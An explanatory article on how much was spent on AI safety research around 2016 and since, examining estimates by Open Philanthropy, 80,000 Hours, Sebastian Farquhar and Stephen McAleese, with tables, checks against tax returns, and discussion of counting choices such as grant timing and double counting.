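# How much was spent on AI safety around 2016, and was the field neglected?

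## The claim of 2015 and 2016, and what it meant

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Part of it is technical research in computer science and mathematics on how to make AI systems reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. The rest, known as strategy and governance, deals with policy, institutions and the conduct of states and companies. In 2015 and 2016 a few funders and career advisers argued that the field deserved far more money and people because the stakes were high and almost nobody worked on the problem. They estimated that the world spent a few million dollars a year on AI safety, compared with billions on making AI more capable.

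The claim comes mainly from Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made risks from advanced AI a priority in 2016. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Both have roots in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money or effort does the most good.

They defined the field fairly broadly. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a review the foundation wrote in 2015 under its old name, Open Philanthropy, describes a call for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a volunteer-run organisation in Boston. FLI asked for technical work on verification (proving that a system has certain formal properties), validity (making sure that a system that meets its specification does not still cause harm), security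 against tampering, and human control over a system once it is running. It also asked about non-technical topics, including legal liability, autonomous weapons, privacy, the labour market and public education. Open Philanthropy's staff remarked that this agenda was open to several interpretations. The choice of interpretation affects any spending figure, because someone who counts labour-market forecasting as AI safety will get a larger total than someone who counts only research on keeping control of very capable machines.

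### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Both organisations used three criteria to choose between problems. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. Tractability is how much progress additional effort would make. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 post that announced Open Philanthropy's new priority, Holden Karnofsky rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability.

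Robert Wiblin (2017) counted neglect in a problem's favour in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, the 80,000 Hours profile of AI safety. He reasoned that the easiest and most useful discoveries are still available where few people have worked, so a newcomer can expect quick progress. Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, applies similar reasoning to poverty. All countries combined give less than $200 billion a year in overseas development aid, while the United States alone spends $1.7 trillion on welfare. People in the poorest countries still die from causes such as contaminated water, which almost never kills anyone in America. By contrast, a social problem that persists in the United States is probably complicated and hard to solve with more resources.

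Low spending on a problem creates only a presumption that large gains remain, since people may leave a problem alone because nobody knows how to make progress on it. Karnofsky had long thought AI risk was important and neglected, but for years his biggest reservation was whether it was tractable. He was concerned about "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years but thought it could quite plausibly be more than a century away, in which case early work might be futile. Conversations about open technical problems later persuaded him that there was useful work to do immediately.

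### Open Philanthropy's review of 2015

GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, first published the review in August 2015 as *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. Its staff called the document a shallow overview. They typically spent a fixed time on such overviews, even if questions remained, and they warned readers that they had not vetted this one to their usual standard.

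The staff listed five other organisations working on the problem: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on the behaviour of very capable AI; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; FLI; and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. They had financial figures for only two. MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in 2014. FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000 for 2013, a figure the staff took from notes of a conversation and rounded to $1 million. For the other three, Coefficient Giving lists only "Not available, new organization".

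The often-repeated figure of "about $1 million a year each" is sound for MIRI and FHI, but it was never a total for the field. Treating it as one would count too much for FHI, which studied threats to humanity in general and spent only part of its budget on AI. It would also leave out three of the five organisations listed, which have no figure, and any safety research inside companies, because the list covers only nonprofit and academic institutes.

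Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million to distribute as research grants, and FLI received about 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy's staff cited the applications as a sign that progress was possible, since they showed that researchers were willing to do the work. The amount requested is also some evidence of a shortage of money, though weaker than it looks, because applicants to a new and well-publicised fund include people with poor projects and people who would have found support elsewhere.

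Musk's gift also shows why honest figures for the same year can differ widely. On the award basis, which counts money in the year it is granted, the gift alone takes the 2015 total past $10 million. On the spending basis, which counts money when the work happens, only a fraction belongs to 2015, because Karnofsky describes the FLI programme as running for three years. An even split would be a little over $3 million a year. Adding the MIRI and FHI figures, which cover slightly different years, gives about $5.5 million a year from the amounts Open Philanthropy had, though its staff did not calculate this total themselves.

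### Karnofsky's argument from gaps

Someone who goes to Karnofsky's 2016 post for the famous small number will not find it in the section on neglectedness. He gave no spending total there. He relied on a survey that Open Philanthropy had made of the researchers, funders and institutions whose work bore on the problem, and he concluded that the cause was highly neglected "in important respects". Karnofsky named these:

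- Only a few organisations concentrated on the risks, most of them with ties to effective altruism, and few of their people had much experience in mainstream machine learning. From recent conversations he believed that some of them could use substantially more money.
- Leading AI researchers had little reason to take part. He wanted them at the front of the work, but thought that neither the culture nor the institutions of their fields rewarded it.
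- Dedicated technical work was small in relation to the number of open technical questions.
- Too few institutions with policy expertise were thinking through how governments, companies and individual researchers should react if transformative AI came near. He felt this gap most keenly on the side of deliberate misuse.
- Large private funders were missing. Musk had paid for most of the FLI programme but had since turned his time, and significant funding, to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Government funders seemed to him heavily constrained, and individual donors gave less or cared about other aspects of the problem.

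Most of these points compare the work under way with the work that Karnofsky thought would be useful. Total spending does not measure that gap. If the world had turned out to spend twice as much on AI safety in 2016 as anyone believed, his argument would have lost little, provided that the technical questions were still open and the policy institutions still absent. An exact count showing a tiny total would not have proved him right either.

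He based the claim on his own judgement, supported by interviews. In the preceding months his team had asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers for an interview, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25. About three-quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Most interviewees did not seem to have spent significant time on the risks. This is direct evidence that the people best placed to help were paying little attention, although the sample is small, the interviews were confidential, and a few prominent researchers whom the team suspected of strong scepticism declined to talk.

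Karnofsky's verdict applied to accidents and misuse involving transformative AI. He tentatively gave less weight to unemployment and inequality caused by automation, in part because he thought those subjects were somewhat less neglected. He also listed the neglect of the cause among his reservations. He called the case for it fairly strong but thought it left "plenty of room for doubt", since well-funded laboratories and many researchers had expressed interest in reducing the risks. He wrote that they might end up pursuing essentially every relevant angle and make Open Philanthropy's efforts superfluous.

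### The figures from 80,000 Hours

The dollar figure that people remember comes from a short announcement published in April 2016 by the career advisers 80,000 Hours. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* called work on the risks from superintelligent machines "mostly neglected" and put total funding for the research at "well under $10 million a year". 80,000 Hours mainly meant research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics on keeping an AI's goals in line with human intentions, a narrower field than the one in FLI's call for proposals. The figure is for annual spending, so it does not conflict with Musk's gift of the year before.

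By 2017 the organisation had an estimate of spending as well as an upper bound. Wiblin expected $9 million to be spent worldwide in 2017 on "research and action" to make sure machine intelligence is developed safely, up from $3 million in 2015. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worked directly on the problem. He added that over 100 times as much money went into speeding up the development of machine intelligence, and 26,000 times as much into biomedical research. Applied to the $9 million figure, these ratios imply more than $900 million a year for AI development and about $234 billion for biomedicine.

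The figures are roughly consistent. Nine million dollars spread over fewer than 100 people is more than $90,000 per person, a plausible cost for a researcher with some overheads. The 2015 figure is close to the $3.3 million in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a total that Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project calculated by adding up organisations' budgets.

The $9 million estimate depends on what counts as safety spending. In the same profile, Wiblin described OpenAI as founded to research how to make AI safe, with $1 billion in funding commitments. Counting even a tenth of those commitments in the year they were made would add $100 million, so the estimate evidently treats most of OpenAI's money as something other than safety spending. That was reasonable, since OpenAI was building AI systems as well as studying their risks, but a generous reader of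 its stated purpose could have counted more. Wiblin also credited one new academic centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, with a budget of several million dollars a year. The world total was so small that how quickly this one centre hired could noticeably change it.

A stricter definition of alignment research would instead lower the total. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, Andrew Critch expressed the figures from Farquhar's database as a share of the world economy. World output was about $75 trillion, so the percentage in his title comes to about $7.5 million. Critch noted that the database defined alignment research much more liberally than he did, so the amount by his definition was smaller.

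80,000 Hours still makes the claim, though it now tends to cite the number of people working in the field. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from February 2026, it estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The chapter *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* in its current career guide puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000. That is at least ten times the 2017 headcount if the two figures cover the same kind of work, which is far from certain.

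### A small total, a small share and a high return

The statements of 2015 to 2017 combine three claims that are easy to confuse. Each could be true or false independently of the others, and each requires different evidence.

The claim that the world spent little on AI safety is about total spending. Testing it requires budgets, grant records and headcounts, as well as a decision about whose work counts. Most errors come from leaving out spending, such as that of a company team that publishes no budget, or from counting the same money twice, such as by adding a donor's grant to the recipient's spending.

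The claim that safety received little compared with capabilities is about a ratio, so it also requires a total for capabilities spending, which is at least as hard to define as the total for safety. Wiblin's "over 100 times" depends on which corporate and academic research one counts as speeding up machine intelligence. Safety spending can also grow while its share shrinks. By Wiblin's figures, safety spending tripled between 2015 and 2017, but if capabilities spending had grown fivefold in those years, safety's share would have fallen.

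The claim that matters most to a donor is that an extra dollar would do unusual good. Economists call the good done by an extra dollar the marginal value of money, as opposed to the average value of what the field already spends. Neither a spending total nor a ratio can establish that claim. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, a 2020 student critique, Rachel Sadoff argued against the 80,000 Hours profile that $9 million is not shown to be too little for safety just because AI developers spend over 100 times as much. Her logic was right, because some problems need only a small budget and others cannot absorb a large one. The evidence has to come from what organisations would do with more money, whether they could find people to hire, and whether the added work would produce anything.

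The advocates were more guarded on this than their headline figures suggest. Karnofsky saw relatively few grants that were ready to make. He described the foundation's bet on AI as a bet of senior staff time, which was scarcer for the foundation than money, and he was unsure it would find very large funding opportunities that year. Coefficient Giving's review of 2015 also raises the concern that if the largest risks are decades away, others may do the most important work once the danger is clear, making early efforts redundant. The staff countered that a mature research field takes years to build and that some risks might come sooner.

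AI researchers as a group were less enthusiastic. The blog Slate Star Codex discussed a survey that asked them how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field. Sixty-three per cent answered less valuable or much less valuable, 28% as valuable, and only about 8% more valuable. The blogger took this to mean that researchers found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. The survey is consistent both with an advocate's view that such attitudes keep a problem neglected and with a sceptic's view that the people who knew the subject best thought extra effort would achieve little.

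Wiblin wrote in 2017 that technical research had "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers", and he expected more large funders to arrive. He gave the problem 8 points out of 12 for neglectedness because its budget was small, but told readers that the main constraint was talent. He therefore advised anyone able to do the research to do it, and thought that taking a well-paid job in order to donate was a reasonable option for people not suited to the other roles. He still saw funding gaps, mainly at less conventional groups such as MIRI that could not get academic grants.

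## Adding up organisations' budgets, 2014 to 2017

Wiblin's figures of $3 million for 2015 and $9 million for 2017 are so close to Farquhar's totals that Wiblin probably copied and rounded them. If so, the agreement is not independent evidence that the figures are right, and much of what people believe about spending in these years depends on the accuracy of Farquhar's count.

Farquhar published the count in February 2017 on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. FLI, whose grants make up a large part of the total, paid for the research. He counted only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent disaster of similar size. His estimates by field, in millions of dollars, were:

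| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| **All technical research** | **0.95** | **2.35** | **4.66** | **5.66** |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
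| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | not given |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

Farquhar's published table has the ethics and outreach figures the other way round. This must be a mistake, because the $1.10 million for 2017 mostly covers two new AI ethics centres, at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. He also gave a second total for 2017, $10.5 million, which includes a guess for one more organisation.

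Technical research accounted for 54% of the total in 2014 and 71% in 2016. If "AI safety" means only technical work, spending in 2016 was $4.7 million, about $2 million less than the usual figure.

Three organisations made up 60% of the total in 2016. MIRI had $1.75 million, FHI had $1.2 million (including a new centre for AI strategy that it ran with FLI money) and DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google, had $1 million. FLI's other grants added $1.8 million across 33 small awards. OpenAI had $0.45 million and Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, had $0.15 million. Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, but he listed 45 programmes, several of them at the same institution.

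The total roughly doubled each year. In 2015, MIRI and the companies each added $0.7 million, and FHI's new centre added the rest. In 2016, about two-thirds of the increase came from FLI's awards, so the field's apparent growth that year depends heavily on when one counts them.

### What Farquhar counted as AI safety

Farquhar included a project if the people running it described it as AI safety or others in the field pointed it out to him. He left out near-term AI policy, as well as research on topics such as verification and transparency when people did it for reasons other than AI safety. He thought the result "moderately-well" represented the community of people who believed they were working on AI safety.

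This rule makes the count feasible, since nobody has to judge the relevance of thousands of computer science papers. It also makes the count depend on who funded the work. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists a $200,000 award for a project at Carnegie Mellon on faster verification of AI-controlled physical systems, which Farquhar counted as technical AI safety. If a government agency had funded the same project, he would probably never have heard of it.

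Farquhar's list omits three of FLI's 37 awards, worth about $323,000 in total. They went to a project on regulating autonomous agents, a project on lethal autonomous weapons and a conference on the future of work. He presumably regarded them as near-term policy, but he included a Stanford project on the transition to an AI economy and a Michigan project on threats from AI to the financial system, which are also close to near-term policy. Under his schedule for FLI grants, the missing awards would have added only about $0.12 million to the 2016 total.

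For organisations that did other things as well, Farquhar estimated the share of their projects that concerned AI safety. This estimate matters most for FHI, whose AI work he put at $0.8 million in both 2014 and 2015, a figure he got from a conversation. If FHI's whole budget was still about $1 million, as it had been in 2013, he was counting four-fifths of it as AI safety. Counting half instead would reduce the 2014 total by $0.3 million, or a sixth.

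### When FLI's grants count as spending

FLI's president, Max Tegmark (2015), announced the awards on 1 July in *And the winners are…*. He expected to pay out about $7 million over three years and said that most projects would start by September. The amounts in FLI's list add up to $6.7 million, a little under the $7.1 million total that FLI reports.

On the award basis, all of this belongs to 2015. Farquhar used the spending basis, so he had to divide the awards between years. He assumed that every grantee except FHI's new centre spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its award in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. He called this a significant assumption, and explained that money usually takes several months to get through a university's bureaucracy. For FHI's new centre, which was awarded $1.5 million, he assumed spending of $0.13 million in 2015 and $0.5 million in each of the next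 two years.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already spent $2.9 million in 2015. About $2.6 million of that (89%) went to grantees, mostly as first instalments. This is about 37% of $7 million, which matches Farquhar's share for 2016 and suggests that he moved FLI's payments a year later to allow for the delay.

A full year is probably too long. Open Philanthropy wrote in an April 2017 update on its contribution to the programme that the projects had been running for one and a half years, so they would have started in the autumn of 2015. The schedule also fits some grantees badly. AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI, received $49,310. Its founder, Katja Grace (2015), wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that she expected the grant to pay for a year's work from September 2015. Farquhar's schedule assigns only $18,000 of the grant to 2016 and nearly two-thirds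 to later years, but on Grace's plan the money would have been spent by then.

If the grantees had instead worked at an even pace for three years from September 2015, they would have spent 11% of their awards in 2015 and 33% in 2016. With FHI's centre left as it is, the total for 2015 rises from $3.3 million to $3.8 million and the total for 2016 falls from $6.6 million to $6.4 million. Using the dates of FLI's payments, 2015 rises to $5.1 million and 2016 falls to $6.3 million. The 2016 total hardly changes under either schedule, but the growth from 2015 to 2016 changes a lot. Spending doubles in Farquhar's figures, rises by about two-thirds at an even pace, and rises by less than a quarter using payment dates.

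Farquhar seems to have applied the same schedule to FLI's own activities, where it makes no sense. FLI spent 5% of its 2015 budget on conferences and 3% on outreach, about $230,000 together. He counts nothing for these activities in 2015 and $80,000 in 2016, which is 37% of the 2015 amount. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI planned to spend about $150,000 on communications staff and at least $150,000 on an AI safety conference in 2016. The staff also worked on subjects other than AI, but his count is probably $100,000 or $200,000 too low here.

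### Putting a price on company researchers

DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain published no budgets for safety research. Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time individuals spent on it. He converted the answers into full-time equivalents (FTE) and allowed $300,000 a year for each to cover pay, overheads and computing.

He thought DeepMind had 3 to 4 FTE at the end of 2016, and OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs". If he meant 0.5 to 1.5 at each, the three companies had between 4 and 7 FTE, which would cost $1.2 million to $2.1 million over a full year. His figure of $1.6 million for 2016 is near the middle of that range and implies 5.3 FTE.

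That counts the staff at the end of the year, though, and most of DeepMind's people had only just arrived. Farquhar put DeepMind's spending at $0.4 million for 2015 and $1 million for 2016. If DeepMind had spent at the 2015 rate through September and, with the larger team, at $1 million a year from October, it would have spent about $0.55 million in 2016. The total for all the organisations that year would then be about $6.1 million.

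The count for 2015 includes $0.15 million for OpenAI, or half a researcher for a year. This is almost certainly a mistake, because OpenAI (2017) stated in a registration form for California's attorney general that it first received assets on 7 January 2016.

Growth in the total can also reflect a higher cost per researcher rather than more researchers. Farquhar noted that several important researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. His method counts someone who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit job for OpenAI as roughly ten times as expensive as before, even if they do the same work. MIRI paid its executive director $70,000 in 2016. If a colleague on similar pay had left for DeepMind and MIRI had not filled the post, MIRI's spending would have fallen by perhaps $80,000 and DeepMind's would have risen by $300,000. Total spending on AI safety would have risen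 by $220,000 with nobody added to the field.

The move might still have increased the amount of useful research, since DeepMind could offer computing power and skilled colleagues. Farquhar accepted that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable there. But a budget count rises with a researcher's pay, whether or not the researcher becomes more productive. At $100,000 per researcher, which is closer to what a nonprofit might pay, the 2016 figure for companies would be $0.5 million and the total $5.5 million. Headcounts are therefore a better guide than spending to how quickly the field grew in these years.

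### Checking the count against tax returns

American charities must report their finances to the tax authorities every year, and the news organisation ProPublica publishes the returns. These can be used to check Farquhar's largest entry. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI spent $947,787 in 2014, $1,652,563 in 2015 and $1,764,736 in 2016. Farquhar's figures of $0.95 million, $1.65 million and $1.75 million are all within 1% of those amounts.

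The growth in MIRI's budget was also real. MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser was its most successful up to then, and it began to expand its research team faster than planned. Its spending rose by 74% that year.

The returns do show some double counting. MIRI's expenses cover everything it paid for, including work under FLI grants. Farquhar included MIRI's full budget and separately listed $0.09 million from an FLI grant for MIRI's research and $0.02 million for AI Impacts, which received its award through MIRI. He therefore probably counted about $0.11 million twice for 2016. He had warned that he might have missed some cases of double counting because so much money passed through intermediaries.

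FLI's returns are harder to use. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists expenses of $1.7 million for 2015, while FLI's annual report lists $2.9 million. This is probably because FLI made grants from a separate fund managed by a community foundation in Silicon Valley, and payments from that fund would not appear in FLI's own accounts. The later years fit Farquhar's schedule better. He attributed about $2.4 million to FLI and its grantees in 2016 and $2.1 million in 2017, and FLI reported expenses of $2.7 million and $2.0 million. This is only a rough check, because of the separate fund and because FLI also worked on nuclear weapons.

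FHI was part of Oxford University and filed no such return. The only other figure to set beside Farquhar's is the one in Open Philanthropy's review of 2015, and at first sight the two disagree. The review's figures for MIRI and FHI add up to about $2.24 million, while Farquhar had $1.75 million for the same two organisations in 2014. The whole gap of $0.49 million comes from what each side chose to count:

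- Open Philanthropy used the $1.24 million that MIRI raised in contributions in 2014. Farquhar used the $0.95 million that MIRI spent. This explains $0.29 million.
- Open Philanthropy used FHI's entire budget for 2013, rounded to $1 million. Farquhar used $0.8 million for the part of FHI's work in 2014 that he considered relevant. This explains the other $0.2 million.

Farquhar's figure is the better one for work done on AI safety in 2014, although for FHI both figures are based on conversations. The tax returns confirm slightly more than half of the total for 2014 and about a quarter of the total for 2016. Most of the rest depends on Farquhar's assumptions about FLI's grantees and the companies.

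### How far the 2016 total can move

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit, taught people to reason and plan better, and some of its students went into AI safety. Farquhar included only $0.04 million for CFAR in 2016, its share of an FLI award for training AI researchers. He knew that CFAR had spent $920,000 in 2015. Civic Intelligence, a website that compiles charities' tax data, lists its 2014 expenses as $817,941. Counting CFAR in full would raise the 2014 total by nearly half but the 2016 total by only about an eighth. There is a good case for leaving most of it out, because teaching general reasoning contributes at best indirectly to AI safety.

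How OpenAI is counted affects the total much more. According to Civic Intelligence, it spent $11.2 million in 2016. Farquhar counted $0.45 million of that, or 4%, for the researchers he believed were working on safety. Counting all $11.2 million would nearly triple the world total.

The table below changes one assumption at a time. Figures are in millions of dollars. The CFAR row assumes that CFAR spent as much in 2016 as in 2015. The OpenAI rows remove the $0.15 million that Farquhar entered for 2015.

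| Assumption | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's count | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| FLI awards booked when FLI granted them | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| FLI project grants booked when FLI paid them | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| FLI project grants spread evenly from September 2015 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| DeepMind's larger team counted only from October 2016 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| CFAR left out entirely | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| CFAR counted in full | 4.2 | 7.4 |
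| A tenth of OpenAI's spending counted | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| Half of OpenAI's spending counted | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| All of OpenAI's spending counted | 3.1 | 17.3 |

Counting FLI's awards in the year they were granted makes the total fall by more than half instead of doubling. Research did not fall like this, since the grantees were at work throughout 2016. Counting by award date is useful for judging whether donors were becoming more interested, but misleading as a measure of how much research was going on. Applying this method consistently would also add the new grants that other funders made in 2016, so $4.3 million is too low as a figure for commitments.

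Counting all of OpenAI's spending is hard to justify, because most of its staff were making AI systems more capable. Counting a tenth would be defensible if one included research that helped with safety without being aimed at it. Unless all of OpenAI's spending is counted, the total for 2016 is between about $6 million and $8 million, with or without CFAR. Farquhar's $6.6 million is a reasonable central estimate for the community he set out to measure. Even the least plausible figure in the table is under $20 million, so the world spent little on AI safety in 2016 whichever figure is used, provided one accepts his decision to leave out similar research done for other reasons.

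### The forecast for 2017

Farquhar's two totals for 2017, $9.09 million and $10.5 million, differ mainly because of CFAR. The lower total comes from his table, which leaves out almost all of CFAR's spending. For his charts he assumed that CFAR would spend $1 million, which brings the total to about $10.1 million. The source of the remaining $0.4 million is unclear. On the same definition in both years, spending was forecast to grow by 39%, from $6.56 million in 2016 to $9.09 million in 2017. Using $10.5 million for 2017 gives an increase of 60%, but the 2016 figure includes almost nothing for CFAR.

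Farquhar called his data for 2017 "a very loose guess". He had not asked the new university centres how fast they expected to hire, and he left out a second round of FLI grants and a centre that the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning. He entered $0.5 million each for centres at Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Wiblin credited the Berkeley centre with several million dollars a year, so the two writers' figures for it differed by at least a quarter of the whole forecast.

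The forecast was accurate for MIRI. Farquhar expected $2 million, plus about $0.1 million from FLI grants, and ProPublica lists MIRI's 2017 expenses as $2.12 million. By then, MIRI's income and spending had diverged widely. It took in $5.94 million that year, almost three times what it spent. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) describes a grant that year of $3.75 million over three years. Adding up donations to MIRI would have suggested that its work had more than doubled since 2016, although its spending had risen by a fifth.

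Farquhar assumed no growth in OpenAI's safety spending and kept his estimate at $0.45 million. OpenAI's total spending rose from $11.2 million to $28.7 million in 2017, according to Civic Intelligence. If safety had kept its 4% share, it would have cost about $1.15 million, and the forecast total would rise to $9.8 million. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2017), its tax return for the year, doesn't show whether it did, because it lists all $28.5 million of programme spending under a single heading that covers both safety research and the development of more capable systems.

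## Adding up grants since 2017

Farquhar had to look into 45 programmes one at a time, which made his count slow to repeat. Later estimates mostly use donors' grant records. Several large funders publish theirs in databases, so one person can download them, label each grant that concerns AI risk, and add up the amounts by year.

Stephen McAleese added up AI safety grants in 2023 and updated his count in January 2025. He included research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. Farquhar had used a similar boundary, but McAleese counted what donors awarded rather than what organisations spent. His count therefore omits the safety teams inside AI companies, whose cost he estimated separately at about $32 million a year. It also includes few gifts from individuals.

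Farquhar's forecast for 2017 was $9.1 million. For 2019, 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grant database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, put spending in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. In McAleese's series the total rises by about $13 million a year on average, with large swings. His amounts for the last two years, in millions of dollars, were:

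| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 13.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment grants | – | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | – | 5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | 4 |
| AI Safety Fund | – | 3 |
| Manifund | – | 1.5 |
| Other | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **90.3** | **111.2** |

The four funders with figures for both years gave $90.3 million in 2023 and $90.8 million in 2024. The total appears to grow by nearly a quarter in 2024, almost entirely because of rows that have no entry for 2023.

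Open Philanthropy provided 57% of the money in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gave another 12%, mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, typically about $25,000, many of them to individuals. Manifund is a website where donors fund projects publicly. OpenAI paid for the Superalignment grants, which supported safety research outside the company.

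AI companies and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. McAleese counted $3 million of this for 2024. Counting by announcement date would have put the full amount in 2023.

Before the 2024 records came out, one of McAleese's readers projected a total of $189 million for that year. That included $30 million for company teams and $20 million for a British government taskforce, neither of which is in McAleese's table. Without them, the projection was $139 million, still $28 million above McAleese's count.

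The largest error concerned FLI. In 2021 it received a gift of cryptocurrency worth $665 million at the time. The reader assumed that FLI could sell the coins for about $300 million and would give the money away over ten years, or $30 million a year. McAleese looked at the programmes FLI announced in 2024 and estimated $5 million. The reader also expected $16 million more from Open Philanthropy than McAleese found, but left out the Superalignment grants and the AI Safety Fund, so some of the errors cancelled out.

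### Double counting and grants that last for years

Funders often give to one another. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and gave it $3.1 million in 2023. Adding up both databases would count this money twice, so McAleese removed these grants from Open Philanthropy's total. Open Philanthropy also gave $5 million to the National Science Foundation's programme, and this money may appear in both rows. Even if all $5 million and the Long-Term Future Fund's entire $4 million were counted twice, removing the duplicates would still leave a total of $102 million for 2024.

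Timing has a larger effect on the totals. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley for five years of work. The whole amount appears under 2021, although an even pace of spending would be $2.2 million a year. To reduce these jumps, McAleese also calculated a moving average in which each year's value is 40% of that year's grants plus 60% of the previous year's average. In symbols, if *G* is the amount granted in a year and *S* is the smoothed value,

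*S*(this year) = 0.4 × *G*(this year) + 0.6 × *S*(last year).

The Berkeley grant then adds $4.4 million in 2021, $2.6 million in 2022 and smaller amounts afterwards, with about 92% of it counted after five years. Spreading grants out this way makes the trend easier to see, but it is only a rough guide to spending because it applies the same pattern to one-year and five-year grants and lags when giving rises quickly.

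A few very large grants can also dominate the totals. Open Philanthropy's median grant for AI safety was about $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million. The clearest example is its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which was more than three times Farquhar's forecast for the whole world that year. Even spread over three years, at $10 million a year, it would have doubled his forecast. In Farquhar's count for 2016, safety was 4% of OpenAI's spending. If only that share of the grant paid for safety research, the grant added $0.4 million a year.

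People in the field also disagree about whether the grant made AI safer. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe critics who think it helped OpenAI succeed, which sped up AI development and made the risks worse. Defenders reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from someone else or a little earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Critics would want to count the grant as capability spending. The $30 million grant is 9% of the $330 million that Campos and Schiff estimate Open Philanthropy had granted to the field by 2023.

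McAleese left the cryptocurrency gift to FLI out of his chart. A strict count by award date would include it, making 2021 look about six times as large as 2024. But most of that money went into reserves, and FLI had spent little of it on AI safety by then. He included some smaller cryptocurrency gifts, such as one of about $15 million to MIRI in 2021, which was several times MIRI's annual spending at the time of Farquhar's count.

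### Grants missing from the databases

The 2024 total has a more serious problem. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). McAleese had found $63.6 million from the same funder, under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

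Timing probably explains some of this gap, because McAleese updated his count in January 2025 and foundations often publish grants months after making them. Some grants never appear in the public database. The total also depends on what is counted. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for the technical AI safety team alone in 2024, which is less than McAleese's figure.

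Replacing McAleese's $63.6 million with $168 million raises the total for 2024 from $111 million to about $216 million, and the foundation's share from 57% to 78%. The larger total is probably more accurate for the field as a whole, since Farquhar and McAleese meant to count fieldbuilding and security work. It may still be too low, because the foundation's description does not mention its grants for AI policy.

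Missing grants can also create a false trend. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, which counts giving to all causes by funders associated with effective altruism, at first suggested a steady decline after 2022. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI. The author added an allowance for unpublished grants, included several more funders, and no longer found a decline. But the corrected years aren't comparable with earlier ones, which include only publicly recorded grants. McAleese's early totals may have the same gap, so these databases can't show exactly how fast giving grew.

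Another reader of that count suggested starting from the charities' own accounts, as Farquhar had. The author had already looked into this and found that data for all the relevant charities was much harder to get than expected.

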